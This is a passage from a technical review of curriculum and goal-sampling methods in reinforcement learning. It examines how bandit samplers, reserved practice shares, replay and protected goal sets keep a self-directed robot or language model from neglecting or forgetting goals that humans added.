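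Their results partly support this. One version with 8 billion parameters scored 70.8 per cent on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, before reinforcement learning. Its score fell to 50.1 during the human-preference stage, then rose to 90.4 during the instruction-following stage. The later stages did not train instruction following directly, but the score was 92.1 after the mathematics stage and still about 90 at the end.

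Wang and colleagues attribute the early drop to training prompts that resembled the IFEval prompts but came with a reward that could conflict with strict instructions. Later stages used more distinct prompts and compatible rewards. A robot might likewise keep its skill with the cup while learning to turn taps, but lose it while learning to throw objects that look like cups. This comparison is an inference, and an average score over many instructions cannot show whether the model stopped following any one of them.

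### Scoring categories by absolute advantage

A curriculum can also move practice between categories without removing any problems. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) treats each type or difficulty of problem as one option in a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice among options with uncertain payoffs. It uses the average absolute advantage as the payoff because larger advantages tend to produce larger changes in the model.

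For a problem with right-or-wrong rewards and success rate p, the mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). A right answer, which occurs with probability p, has an absolute advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)). A wrong answer, which occurs with probability 1 − p, has one of p/√(p(1 − p)). Weighting each by its probability gives

2p(1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) = 2√(p(1 − p)).

The score is 1 at 50 per cent success, 0.6 at 90 per cent, about 0.2 at 99 per cent and zero at 0 or 100 per cent. It is twice the score that *Goldilocks RL* uses, so it is also highest for tasks of medium difficulty, whether or not the model is improving.

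A category's score is an average over separate problems, so a category scores zero if the model always solves half of its problems and never solves the rest. But one neglected problem can go unnoticed among the others in its category, as with the modules in CURIOUS.

Chen and colleagues keep a running score Q for each category and choose categories by Boltzmann sampling:

p(c) = exp(Q(c)/τ) / Σ exp(Q/τ),

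where the sum covers all categories. The temperature τ controls how strongly the sampler favours high scores. Every category keeps some chance of selection, but that chance can be tiny. Suppose the robot treats each goal as a category, with its four human-added goals scoring 0 and the other 196 scoring 1. At τ = 1, each human-added goal gets about 19 episodes per block. At τ = 0.2, it gets about one episode in every three blocks. The running score also updates only when the sampler chooses the category, so the robot could forget a goal long before its score changed.

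Chen and colleagues tested the method on a model with 3 billion parameters, using three kinds of puzzle at three levels of difficulty. In one kind, Countdown, the model combines numbers to reach a target. With random mixing, accuracy on Countdown puzzles harder than those in training improved at first, then collapsed partway through, while with the bandit curriculum it stayed stable.

Random mixing and the bandit have almost equal final scores, 41.8 and 42.8 per cent, because Chen and colleagues report the best saved version of each model. Random mixing gave Countdown about a third of training throughout, so a steady share of practice did not by itself preserve the skill. Chen and colleagues show only one curve for each method, which is not enough to establish the cause of the collapse.

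### Scoring problems by improvement

Gu, Light and colleagues (2026), in *ACTOR-CURATOR*, discuss the same absolute-advantage formula but use a different score in their main method. A small language model, the curator, learns to choose individual problems for a larger model. After each update, the system estimates how much the larger model improved on the problems chosen. With right-or-wrong rewards, the score it is estimating amounts to

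importance × (new success rate − old success rate),

where importance is the problem's weight in the overall objective.

The curator's score for a problem is signed learning progress, or how much better or worse the model gets at it over a single update. If an update makes the model worse at a problem, the negative score makes the curator less likely to choose that problem again. If the model forgets a problem while the curator isn't choosing it, the curator gets no feedback about the loss. The method assumes every problem keeps a minimum chance of entering the candidate pool, but the curator can still decline to choose it from that pool.

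The method reached 36.4 per cent on a set of pattern puzzles, compared with 27.9 for the bandit of Chen and colleagues. Replacing the improvement score with absolute advantage made the method less effective. But on MATH500, a set of competition problems, sampling evenly did slightly better, with 83 per cent against the method's 81. Gu and colleagues report the best result within the first 100 training steps, so forgetting after the peak would not show up in these figures.

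### When one task family loses practice

Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC*, argue that absolute advantage can keep a sampler on tasks that have stopped improving. They therefore multiply it by a factor based on recent progress:

score = (1 + relative progress) × mean absolute advantage.

Relative progress is the recent trend in a task family's reward, divided by the combined size of the trends in all the families. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics, programming and knights-and-knaves puzzles, which involve working out which characters always lie. After 50 steps of even sampling, the puzzles made up about 60 per cent of practice for the next 150 steps. Their share then fell, settling at about a quarter as the model stopped improving on them.

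The method chooses a family by Thompson sampling. It estimates each family's score and the uncertainty in that estimate, draws a random value from each resulting distribution, and picks the family with the highest value. When Yu and colleagues replaced this with Boltzmann sampling, final accuracy on the puzzles was 83.7 per cent, compared with 88.8 per cent for the full method. They attribute the lower accuracy to a collapse in the puzzles' share of practice once the other families had higher scores.

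The size of that collapse is uncertain. The comparison table gives accuracy, not practice shares, and the printed Boltzmann formula could not reduce any of the three shares below about 9 per cent. Applying it to the scores from late in the full method's run gives the puzzles about 30 per cent, more than the quarter they received, though the scores in the Boltzmann run may have been different. Accuracy also remained well above the 64 per cent achieved with equal sampling, and the final accuracy does not show whether the model forgot some puzzles or learned fewer in the first place.

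Another comparison suggests a larger loss, this time in mathematics. With the absolute-advantage bandit, the same model scored 53.5 per cent on MATH500, compared with 72.7 under even sampling. Yu and colleagues attribute the low score to puzzles displacing mathematics practice. However, they report identical figures for a version of their own method that lacks the progress factor and uses a different sampler, so one set may be a mistake. With a larger model, the bandit scored 82.0 per cent, compared with 64.8 under even sampling.

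Thompson sampling has a mechanism for returning to a neglected task family that Boltzmann sampling lacks. Yu and colleagues add 0.02 to the variance of each family's estimated score after every step, while new practice reduces the uncertainty. After 50 steps without practice, a family's estimate would have a standard deviation of at least 1. That is several times the gaps between the families' scores late in the full run, which were up to about 0.2. The sampler would therefore soon try the family again, even if its last recorded score was low. Yu and colleagues tested this method with at most nine categories and leave open how to extend it to individual problems.

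## How much lasting practice does a reserved share of episodes guarantee?

A person can protect human-added goals from crowding by reserving a fixed fraction of practice for them. Before each episode, the robot makes a random draw. With probability ρ, the reserved share, it picks one of the k human-added goals, each with equal probability. Otherwise the ordinary sampler chooses from the whole pool, which still includes those k goals. If the ordinary sampler gives goal i a share s_i, the goal's total practice share is

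p_i = ρ/k + (1 − ρ) × s_i.

Because s_i cannot be negative, p_i is always at least ρ/k. The size of the pool affects only s_i, so even if the robot invented a million goals and s_i shrank almost to nothing, ρ/k would stay the same. Over T episodes, the goal gets at least ρT/k attempts on average, so its guaranteed practice grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

With ρ = 0.05 and k = 4, each human-added goal gets at least 125 episodes in every 10,000. Over the first million episodes, the reserve alone gives each of these goals 12,500 attempts, compared with about 12 for a goal at the floor in the growing pool described earlier. With the reserve, the robot would need at most 4,000 episodes, on average, to open the jar for the first time, compared with 50,000 at the floor even in a fixed pool.

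A higher exploration floor could not guarantee a goal 125 episodes per block. Even at ε = 1, when the robot ignores learning progress and spreads all its practice evenly, each of the 200 goals gets only 50. The reserve takes only 500 episodes per block, which reduces practice on each of the other 196 goals by 5 per cent.

The extra attempts also give the ordinary sampler better evidence. If the robot counts practice attempts as tests, it collects 20 new results on the cup in about 1,600 episodes instead of 20,000. Its chance of opening the jar at least once in a block rises from 18 to 92 per cent. Each success counts as learning progress, which can lead the sampler to choose the jar more often outside the reserve.

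### What happens as people add more goals

The guarantee still shrinks as k grows. The table shows the effect per block of 10,000 episodes.

| Human-added goals | Reserved episodes for each, ρ = 0.05 | Reserve needed to give each 125 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 125 | 5% |
| 20 | 25 | 25% |
| 50 | 10 | 62.5% |
| 80 | About 6 | 100% |

With 50 human-added goals, the reserve gives each one no more practice than the original floor did. If people kept adding goals at a steady rate, each goal's reserved practice would grow only logarithmically, as it does when the robot enlarges the pool. People therefore have to enlarge the reserve, retire old goals or accept less practice on each. The same problem arises with stored robot data. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) divides a limited store of past demonstrations equally among tasks, so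 each new task leaves less space for the others.

### What bandit theory guarantees, and at what cost

The random draw provides 125 episodes only on average. The standard deviation is about 11, so an unlucky goal might get just over 100. Some bandit algorithms remove this uncertainty. Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, require that after any number of trials t, each option i has had at least

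⌊r_i × t⌋

trials, where r_i is its guaranteed fraction and the brackets mean rounding down. Their method counts the trials of each option. If any option has fallen behind its quota, the method chooses the one furthest behind. Otherwise, a learning algorithm chooses freely. The proof holds for any learning algorithm, so the robot could use its ordinary sampler.

The proof also requires each r_i to be less than 1 divided by the number of options. With 200 goals as separate options, the limit is 0.5 per cent, or 50 episodes per block, below the 1.25 per cent that each human-added goal needs. A designer could raise the limit to 20 per cent by treating the rest of the pool as a single fifth option. Each human-added goal would then be certain to get 125 attempts in the first 10,000 episodes. Attempts chosen by the ordinary sampler would count towards that total, whereas in the random scheme they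 are additional.

Li, Liu and Ji (2019), in *Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints*, allow any achievable set of fractions but guarantee them only as long-run averages. Their algorithm gives each option a debt that grows by the option's required fraction, r_i, every round and falls by one when the option is chosen. It then weighs these debts against expected rewards. Giving rewards more weight reduces the reward lost but delays meeting the quotas. When Patil and colleagues tested the algorithm on three options, the largest shortfall grew for some time before it disappeared.

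The cost of a quota can grow without limit. If option i pays Δ_i less per trial than the best option, the quota alone costs about

r_i × Δ_i × T

over T trials. Without a quota, a standard algorithm called UCB1 soon learns to avoid a poor option, and its expected loss on that option is at most about 8 ln(T)/Δ_i. With r_i = 0.0125 and Δ_i = 0.5, a million trials cost about 6,250 units of reward under the quota and at most about 220 without it. Ten million trials multiply the first figure by ten but raise the second only to about 260. For the robot, the worst case is the box on the unreachable shelf, which would take 12,500 of every million episodes and teach the robot little or nothing.

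These estimates assume that an option's average payoff stays the same, but a robot's competence changes with practice. *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2023) distinguishes "rising" bandits, in which an option's payoff rises the more often the learner chooses it, from "rotting" ones, in which it falls. If the payoff is learning progress, a human-added goal such as the jar can do both, with a payoff that rises as the robot starts to learn it and falls as the robot masters it. Forgetting also changes the payoff while the robot practises something else.

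The guaranteed number of attempts still holds under these changes because it depends only on counting, but the estimated loss does not. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022) shows that when payoffs rise only with practice, choosing the option with the highest current payoff is not always the best policy, even for a learner that knows every payoff. Forced practice on the jar might therefore produce a gain instead of a loss.

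Wang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *Online Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Long-Term Fairness Constraints*, come closer to the robot's situation by studying options whose states change over time. They guarantee each option a minimum long-run fraction of selections, and in their analysis the average shortfall and the average lost reward both shrink towards zero. But in their model each option's state changes independently of the others, whereas in a shared network, practice on the towel can alter the robot's skill with the cup. None of these results shows how much competence a given number of attempts produces.

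### How small a share is enough?

No known study tests a reserve for single human-added goals in a self-directed agent. The closest evidence on retention comes from language models that train on new text with some of their old text mixed in. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025), Bethune, Grangier and colleagues trained models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, including emails, legal documents and mathematics exercises. They drew each training example from the old text with a set probability, the same kind of random draw that the reserve uses. They tested shares of old text from 0 to 5 per cent and concluded that 1 per cent was enough to prevent forgetting.

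Their fitted formula suggests that "prevent" is too strong for some subjects. In it, the part of forgetting that depends on p is proportional to

1 / (1 + Bp)^α,

where B and α vary with the subject. Using their estimates, a 1 per cent share removes about 97 per cent of this forgetting when a model trains on mathematics exercises, 75 per cent for scientific papers and only about half for Wikipedia. They also stopped each run where the model did best on the new text, so the results do not cover indefinite training.

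Longer training on very different material can require more old text. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) trained models on hundreds of billions of tokens, while the experiments of Bethune and colleagues used at most 30 million unique tokens of new text. It found that a model trained mostly on English needed more old text when it moved to German than when it moved to a similar English collection.

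In *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a 9-billion-parameter model learned from German text. Its loss on general text, a measure of prediction error, rose by 0.419 without old text, by 0.035 when old text made up 17 per cent of training, and by 0.019 at 32 per cent. A 17 per cent share therefore prevented most of the rise, and nearly doubling that share prevented only a little more.

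Results at about 5 per cent are less reassuring. *SuRe* (2025) varied how often a language model revisited old examples while learning a series of tasks. Under the simplest random method, final accuracy fell from 71.0 per cent with one old example for every two new ones to 66.3 per cent with one for every 16, or about 6 per cent of the total.

A larger reserve usually slows other learning. In *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2026), raising the share of general text from 0 to 50 per cent reduced forgetting but steadily worsened learning of medical text. However, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that including some old data helped a model learn a new task in all three subjects tested. With the best share of old data, a model learned as much about mathematics as it would have from 1.49 times as much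 data with no old data included. Practice on human-added goals might also help the robot with its own goals, if both kinds of goal use some of the same skills.

The results for robots depend heavily on the starting model. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained simulated robots on sequences of ten tasks, keeping a share of the demonstrations from each earlier task. When it kept 2 per cent, large pretrained models lost about 10 to 20 percentage points of success on old tasks, while small models trained from scratch lost 40 to 50. When it kept 0.2 per cent, all the models forgot almost everything. The 2 and 0.2 per cent measure how much data was kept, not how often the robots trained on it. The robots also learned by imitation, so every stored example showed a success, whereas an attempt at the jar usually fails.

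Experiments with self-generated questions use another measure of human input, the number of human examples. When Yu and colleagues cut theirs from about 11,600 to 2,300 (1 per cent of the full dataset), the 8-billion-parameter model's average score still improved almost half as much. A measure of variety in the generated questions stayed stable with human examples, but fell from 35 to below 20 within 50 training steps without them. Human examples from a subject also tended to help most in that subject.

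That human set was not a reserve, because the system trained only on questions of medium difficulty and could drop a human question once the model had mastered it. A theoretical paper, *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026), comes closer to specifying a minimum share. It proves that repeated training on a model's own output remains stable if the ratio of human to generated data exceeds a threshold. This stability applies to the model's output as a whole, so the model could still lose individual skills.

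A 5 per cent reserve is a reasonable starting point for the robot, but not a proven minimum. It concentrates practice on four goals, whereas a small share of old text has to protect a model's general knowledge. The evidence also concerns skills that a model already has, so it is more relevant to retaining the cup skill than to learning the jar skill.

### Does a reserve waste practice?

Half of this reserve may achieve nothing, because the robot has mastered the cup and cannot reach the box. These two goals take up 250 episodes per block, or 2.5 per cent of all practice. That is far less than the 4,900 episodes that went to stuck goals in the noisy pool described earlier, but it continues for as long as the robot trains and rises if the person adds more goals of either kind.

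Practice on the cup may still preserve the skill, and failures with the box are informative. With the reserve, the person could rule out a 0.2 per cent success rate with the box after about 120,000 episodes, compared with 1.5 million at the floor. After that, it is hard to justify continuing to use 125 episodes per block on the box.

### Dividing the reserve by need

The robot could instead give more of the reserve to the goals that need it most. Thede and colleagues tested a similar idea in language models. Their method, Replay on Demand, scores old text by how much worse the model predicts it now than before the new training. It scores new text by how much worse the model predicts it than a reference model that has already learned the new material. The highest-scoring items, old or new, enter the next training batch.

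Old text starts with no share of training because the model has not yet forgotten anything. By the end of the runs, its share had risen to between 19 and 32 per cent. Compared with fixed schemes that used the same average share, the method reduced forgetting and improved learning of the new text. However, for the 9-billion-parameter model learning from German text, a fixed 32 per cent share led to slightly less forgetting but slightly worse learning of the new text.

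For the robot, a simple measure of need is the gap between its competence C_i and a target set by the person:

need_i = max(0, target_i − C_i).

Suppose the target is a 90 per cent success rate for all four goals, and the robot succeeds every time with the cup, half the time with the towel, 2 per cent of the time with the jar and never with the box. Dividing the 500 reserved episodes in proportion to how far each goal falls short of the target gives the cup none, the towel 92, the jar 202 and the box 206, so the impossible goal gets the largest share.

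Replay on Demand largely avoids this mistake because its reference model also fails on text that no model can learn, so such text gets a low score. But the robot has no reference for what it could achieve with the box. The person would have to provide one, perhaps from a similar robot, or limit how long a goal can receive reserved episodes without a success.

If the reserved episodes are divided among goals by need, every goal should still get some. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) trained models on new invented biographies and mixed in old ones to prevent forgetting. Spreading the old biographies widely across people worked better than using about the same total amount to repeat two each for half of the people and none for the rest.

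### Releasing the unused part

Replay on Demand can safely start without training on old text because it checks a sample of old text at every step, including items it does not then train on. But the robot can check a goal only by attempting it, so if it released all of the cup's reserved practice, it would depend on the slow tests described earlier to detect a loss.

*Efficient Resource Allocation with Fairness Constraints in Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2022) requires the algorithm to choose each option at least η times in any interval of length L. This rule suits the problem because it prevents the long gaps that a long-run average would allow. With η = 20 and L = 10,000, the four human-added goals would always keep 80 of their 500 episodes. The robot would divide the other 420 by need and release them to the ordinary sampler when no goal needed them. If the person had limited the box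 to its 20 tests, the towel would get about 151 episodes and the jar 309. Once the robot had mastered both, the reserve would take up only 0.8 per cent of practice.

Twenty tests per block would usually reveal a serious loss. If success with the cup fell from 95 to 85 per cent, one set of tests would probably miss the drop under the alarm rule described earlier, but ten sets would have about an 84 per cent chance of producing at least one alarm. If the cup were the only goal below target after an alarm, it could get 440 episodes in the next block, compared with 125 under an equal division.

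Under this arrangement, each goal is guaranteed only 20 attempts per block, or 0.2 per cent of practice, however large the pool becomes. It gets more only if tests show that it needs more. This minimum still exceeds the roughly 0.12 per cent that prevented collapse in the Minecraft experiment by Kanitscheider and colleagues, although that experiment used a low standard of success. A person who needs the robot to succeed 99 times in 100 should probably reserve more than the minimum, because 20 tests will rarely distinguish a 99 per cent success rate from a 95 per cent one.

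## What must a protected set of human goals protect?

A reserve guarantees attempts at a goal only while the goal stays in the robot's pool. To keep it there, a designer could add it to a protected set, a list of goals that the robot's own rules may not remove or redefine. The list does little by itself, because "Put the cup on the shelf" could stay on it for years while the robot trained on other goals, came to count the wrong outcomes as success, or lost the skill from its network.

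### The place in the pool

A goal can be on the list without being available for practice. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, trained agents on 512 goals in Craftax. Their sampler chose only goals the agent had already reached at least once, to avoid goals far out of reach. Under that rule, the robot would not try to open the jar until it had opened one by accident. A protected set therefore has to override any rule about which goals are eligible.

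An agent could also lose a goal because of memory limits. The agent in *A Song of Ice and Fire* keeps its list of known goals in its store of past episodes. If a similar agent deleted old episodes to save space, it could delete a goal along with the last episode that achieved it. Keeping the protected goals in a separate file would prevent this.

### Practice without training

An agent that learns by replay trains on batches of steps from stored episodes, so how often it attempts a goal and how often it trains on that goal are separate decisions.

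CURIOUS uses learning progress for both. Colas and colleagues divide the store by module, and an episode goes into a module's section if it changed the relevant outcome, such as the position of the first cube. Each training batch then takes

⌊batch size × p_i⌋

steps from module i's section, where p_i is the module's practice probability and the brackets mean rounding down.

The rounding is harmless with four modules, because each has a share of at least 10 per cent. With 200 single goals, it could leave a goal with no training. At the floor, the cup goal has a share of 0.1 per cent. In an illustrative batch of 256 steps, that is 0.256 of a step, which rounds down to zero. Even if the reserve made the robot attempt the cup goal 125 times per block, the robot would never train on it. If the reserve applied to training as well, the cup goal would get three steps in every batch.

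Even the steps that enter a batch may train the robot on a different goal, because of relabelling. In the usual form, hindsight relabelling, the agent replaces the goal of a stored attempt with an outcome it reached later in the same episode. If the robot tries to push a cube into a corner and the cube stops in the middle of the table, the robot can treat the attempt as a successful push to the middle. The record is still valid because the same actions would have moved the cube the same way whatever the goal.

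CURIOUS relabels steps in this way with 80 per cent probability. This can help with a human-added goal that the robot happens to achieve while practising something else. But if the cube never reaches the corner, about four-fifths of the training from those attempts is on pushing it to other places, and the rest contains only failures. *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) identifies this as a basic limit of relabelling, which works only if exploration sometimes reaches the wanted goal. The chance of that falls exponentially as the goal gets further from the starting state.

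### Rare goals in the replay store

*A Song of Ice and Fire* tested how the division of replay affects rare goals. Its agent acted in the kitchen of ScienceWorld, a text-only simulation of household science, where the hardest goals involved boiling or freezing water. After each episode, a simulated partner told the agent which of 14 goals it had achieved, and the agent stored the episode under those goals.

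Easy goals soon dominate such a store. In 800,000 steps of random action, an agent produced an open, empty freezer 4,975 times and a running sink with water in it 68 times. It never reached any of the hard goals.

The standard agent picked a goal at random, with every goal equally likely, and then picked a stored episode to train on for that goal. About half of the chosen episodes were successes. A second version picked goals in proportion to the number of steps stored for each, much as ordinary replay does. Over ten runs each, the standard agent's final score averaged 71.9, against 50.3 for the second version. On the hard goals, the averages were 50.5 and 17.2. Hard-goal scores varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 48 and 36 points, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Finer adjustments, such as favouring goals of intermediate difficulty in replay, made hardly any difference.

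Giving each goal an equal share of replay stops helping when relabelling creates too many goals. When the partner named everything the agent had achieved, the agent collected about 50,000 goals, many of them describing containers inside other containers. It scored zero on the 14 goals that mattered, although this version ran for only half as long. With equal shares, those 14 goals would together get about 0.03 per cent of the replay. Switching relabelling off does not solve the problem, because an agent without it scored only 4.2. The robot's four human-added goals would need a reserved share of training updates as well as of practice.

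### Newer ways to reuse attempts

Matthews and colleagues train every goal on every step, so they don't have to divide the replay among goals. Their network takes only the current situation as input and evaluates each action for all 512 goals at once. Training was 34 per cent slower than with one goal per step, but relabelling every step 512 times would have been 264 times slower still.

Across all 512 goals, the method had a higher average success rate than standard methods, but it did worse on some easy goals, probably because the all-goals network had to spread its capacity over the whole set. Matthews and colleagues therefore paired it with an ordinary goal-conditioned network. Trained alone, the ordinary network never learned to collect coal. When the two were paired, the all-goals network learned to collect coal early but imperfectly, and its successes gave the ordinary network examples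 to learn from.

A designer could give the robot such a network for just its four protected goals, so that any episode in which the cup reached the shelf would train that skill. But the method needs a fixed list of goals, and Matthews and colleagues leave adding goals during training to future work. It would also do little to train the robot to open the jar until the robot had opened it at least once.

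Related tasks can help before that first success. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to relabel robots' failed attempts. In one example, a robot was told to put a green container in a bowl but put a roll of tape there instead. From the video, the model generated an instruction that matched what the robot had done, and the robot trained on that instruction too.

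In simulation, robots trained this way matched the best performance of standard training after about 6 steps instead of 30. On a physical arm, success rose from zero to 56 per cent within 160 attempts, compared with 22 per cent under standard training. The relabelled tasks cannot replace the original task, because training on it continues unchanged alongside them. But people chose all the target tasks, and no pool of self-generated goals competed with them.

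*Off-Context GRPO* (2026) changes the prompt for a hard reasoning problem before a language model attempts it, so that the model can succeed. It then corrects the update to apply to the original problem, which keeps the person's goal as the target of training.

### The test of success

The robot learns whatever its test rewards, so a faulty test can redirect a protected goal without changing a word of it. This matters most for goals the robot rarely achieves. Suppose the robot opens the jar in 2 per cent of attempts and the test wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the failures. The recorded success rate is then

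0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.069,

and about 71 per cent of the recorded successes are false. Most of the reward would go to something other than opening the jar.

Xu and colleagues had to guard against a similar fault. A vision-language model asked to describe a video will usually supply some instruction, even if the robot moved only by accident. So they gave the model a list of the objects present and let it answer that nothing meaningful had happened. A separate query then checked each attempt against the new instruction and counted "unsure" as half a success. Removing any of these options reduced the method's benefit.

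A fixed rule keeps the test from changing but can still be too easy to satisfy. In *A Song of Ice and Fire*, the agent meets a goal if the goal's exact words appear in the description of the room, so the goal "the agent" is always met.

Tests of success that the agent learns can also change over time. IMAGINE trains its achievement function on its partner's sentences. If a robot learned in the same way and people began to say "on the shelf" loosely, its test might start to accept a cup left beside the shelf. The robot would then record nearly perfect competence, and a reserve divided by need would release the practice time held for the cup.

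To prevent this, the person could keep a set of example scenes, including near misses, and require every new version of the test to classify them correctly. If a test wrongly accepts 5 per cent of near misses, trying it on fifty that were kept out of training would reveal at least one error about 92 per cent of the time.

### The network weights

Giving each skill its own network is the most direct way to stop one skill from overwriting another. But when Colas and colleagues gave each module its own network, learning took almost twice as many episodes as with a single network. The separate networks shared all their stored episodes, so a lack of data does not explain the gap. Colas and colleagues suggest that a single network can reuse what it learns for one module on similar ones.

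Using separate networks prevents interference but also prevents this transfer. Colas and colleagues propose a compromise in which several networks each handle a subset of the modules. Quick tests suggested that one network could manage at least ten achievable modules, but they expected it to fail with many more.

Large pretrained models change the comparison. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, trained robot models on one task after another by reinforcement learning. They froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. They compared one adapter shared across all tasks with a separate adapter for each task, and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that earlier tasks depend on. The table gives results on two sets of simulated tasks, averaged over three runs. Forgetting is the average drop in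 success rate on earlier tasks, in percentage points.

| Method | Final success, spatial tasks | Final success, object tasks | Forgetting | Transfer to later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared adapter | 81% | 93% | 0.3 and 1.0 | 3.9 and 7.1 |
| Separate adapters | 80% | 92% | 0 | 0 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 66% | 83% | 0.7 and 0.1 | 1.5 and 10.0 |

The shared adapter showed almost no forgetting, and it still retained its skills well over a sequence of 30 tasks. Separate adapters eliminated the remaining forgetting, but they also eliminated all transfer between tasks. Protecting the weights mainly made new tasks harder to learn.

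This result depends on the whole training set-up. On the spatial tasks, final success with a shared network fell from 81 per cent to 30 when Hu and colleagues used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, to 13 when they used a small network, and to 7 when they updated all the weights instead of an adapter. Consistent with this, *Towards Continual Motion-Language Agents* (2026), which covers models trained on paired examples of text and movement, describes strong forgetting as typical when later tasks overwrite a single adapter.

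*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* studied robots that learned by imitation. When one large model trained on each new task alone, its performance on earlier object tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points. Elastic weight consolidation reduced the drop only to 61 points, while replaying old demonstrations eliminated it.

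A robot with a small network trained from scratch should therefore not rely on a shared network to preserve its human-added goals. With only four such goals, it could save a copy of the network whenever it mastered one and use that copy when the person asked for the skill. The copy would not forget the skill, but it could not adapt if a camera shifted, as in the sensor fault that Colas and colleagues introduced, so the robot would keep reaching for the wrong place.

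### Who may change the set

The protection restricts only the agent's own rules, so people can still change the set. It works only if the list of goals and the tests are stored where the agent cannot write to them. Some language-model agents keep their goals in files they edit themselves, and a routine rewrite could delete a protected goal from such a file.

A person could withdraw a goal at any time, for example after replacing the shelf with a cupboard. Withdrawal has to cover everything that protection covered. If the robot only deletes the goal from the list, relabelling may keep assigning old episodes to it, and the skill stays in the network. Someone who withdraws a goal because it is dangerous would also need a rule that forbids the robot from carrying it out.

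Goals could also expire. At 125 reserved episodes per block, a forgotten goal with a limit of 20 blocks would use at most 2,500 reserved episodes before returning to the ordinary sampler. But a goal can expire while the person still wants it, so the robot should ask the person before the limit is reached.

Repeated failure is another reason to review a goal. Suppose the robot reports any goal that it fails 149 times in a row. If its true success rate on a goal were 1 per cent, it would have a 22 per cent chance of failing all of the next 149 attempts. Automatically removing every reported goal would therefore remove some that the robot could learn. The person could instead add easier steps, limit the goal to occasional tests, or withdraw it.

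Protecting a goal can preserve a mistake. People sometimes ask for the wrong thing or change their minds, and they may be better off if the sampler drifts away from an old request. Goals that the agent can't remove need not be permanent if people can remove them easily, but this relies on people remembering what they asked for.

Forgotten goals that the robot cannot achieve may do limited harm. In one version of *A Song of Ice and Fire*, the agent had 100 nonsense goals as well as the usual 14, so it pursued something impossible in about 88 per cent of episodes. Its average score was 67.7, not significantly below the standard agent's 71.9, because its attempts still led to useful situations that the partner could label. But if the robot can achieve an outdated goal, protecting that goal keeps the robot good at something nobody wants. The robot should therefore ask about the goals it has mastered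 as well as those it keeps failing.

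## When does re-injecting human goals at intervals work?

A protected goal stays in the robot's pool, but the sampler can still stop choosing it. Re-injection returns such a goal to practice for a short time. The robot could use that time to retry opening the jar, which it rarely manages, or to refresh its skill with the cup before it forgets. The evidence is better for the first use.

### Rehearsing failed proposals

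In the closest experiment, *Help Me Explore*, Akakzia and colleagues paired GANGSTR (the arm with five blocks and about 70,000 possible arrangements) with a simulated partner. The partner had a map that linked any two arrangements one block move apart, and it kept a list of every arrangement the arm had produced so far.

In a social episode, the partner first proposes a stepping stone, an arrangement that the arm has already found and that has an undiscovered neighbour on the map. If the arm builds it, the partner proposes the neighbour. For example, after the arm builds a tower of four blocks, the partner might ask for a fifth on top. If the arm fails to build the neighbour, it stores the pair of goals.

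In all other episodes the arm chooses its own goals. Half the time it picks a stored pair at random and attempts both goals in order, just as it would with the partner. Otherwise it uses its ordinary sampler.

Akakzia and colleagues varied the share of social episodes, with five training runs for each setting. They tested the agents on 11 classes of block arrangement, including towers, pyramids and combinations of the two. Agents without a partner never mastered the hardest classes, such as towers of four or five blocks. Making 0.1 per cent of episodes social raised average success significantly, and at 0.2 per cent the agents discovered every class. Agents with 5 or 20 per cent learned faster than agents that followed the partner in every episode.

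Rehearsal mattered most when the partner rarely intervened. When 0.2 per cent of episodes were social, agents that could not rehearse stored pairs struggled, while those that could reached high success. At 20 per cent, agents succeeded either way, but rehearsal made them faster. This may be because an agent that has stored some pairs rehearses in about half of its own episodes, which gives about 250 rehearsals per social episode at 0.2 per cent but only two at 20 per cent.

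With rehearsal and 20 per cent social episodes, the partner ran out of stepping stones about 30 per cent of the way through training. The agents continued without the partner and still mastered the test arrangements. But they could keep practising those arrangements, so this does not show how long a skill lasts without practice.

Akakzia and colleagues also tried a learning-progress sampler without a partner. It grouped the arrangements the agent had found into the 11 test classes, chose a class by learning progress, and picked a random arrangement from that class. This worked better than choosing evenly among all discovered arrangements, but not as well as 0.2 per cent social episodes with rehearsal. The sampler could choose only arrangements the agent had already found, so the comparison mostly shows the value of proposing new goals and is weak evidence about keeping old ones.

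Proposals alone were not enough either, as agents with 0.2 per cent social episodes did far worse without GANGSTR's planned routes through easier arrangements. A person who re-injects the jar goal may likewise need to make sure the robot can first reach a useful starting point, such as a firm grip on the lid.

The tiny share of social episodes may not be enough for other tasks. In the doctoral thesis *Teaching Predicate-based Autotelic Agents*, Akakzia (2022) supplied goals at fixed rates to other simulated robots. On a pick-and-place task, success on the supplied goals was 63 per cent when the robot trained only on its own goals, 89 per cent when a fifth of its training goals were supplied, and 99 per cent when half were. On a task that involved turning an egg-shaped object, the rate made no clear difference, because the robot's random movements already produced a wide variety of goals.

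### Which goals stay in rehearsal?

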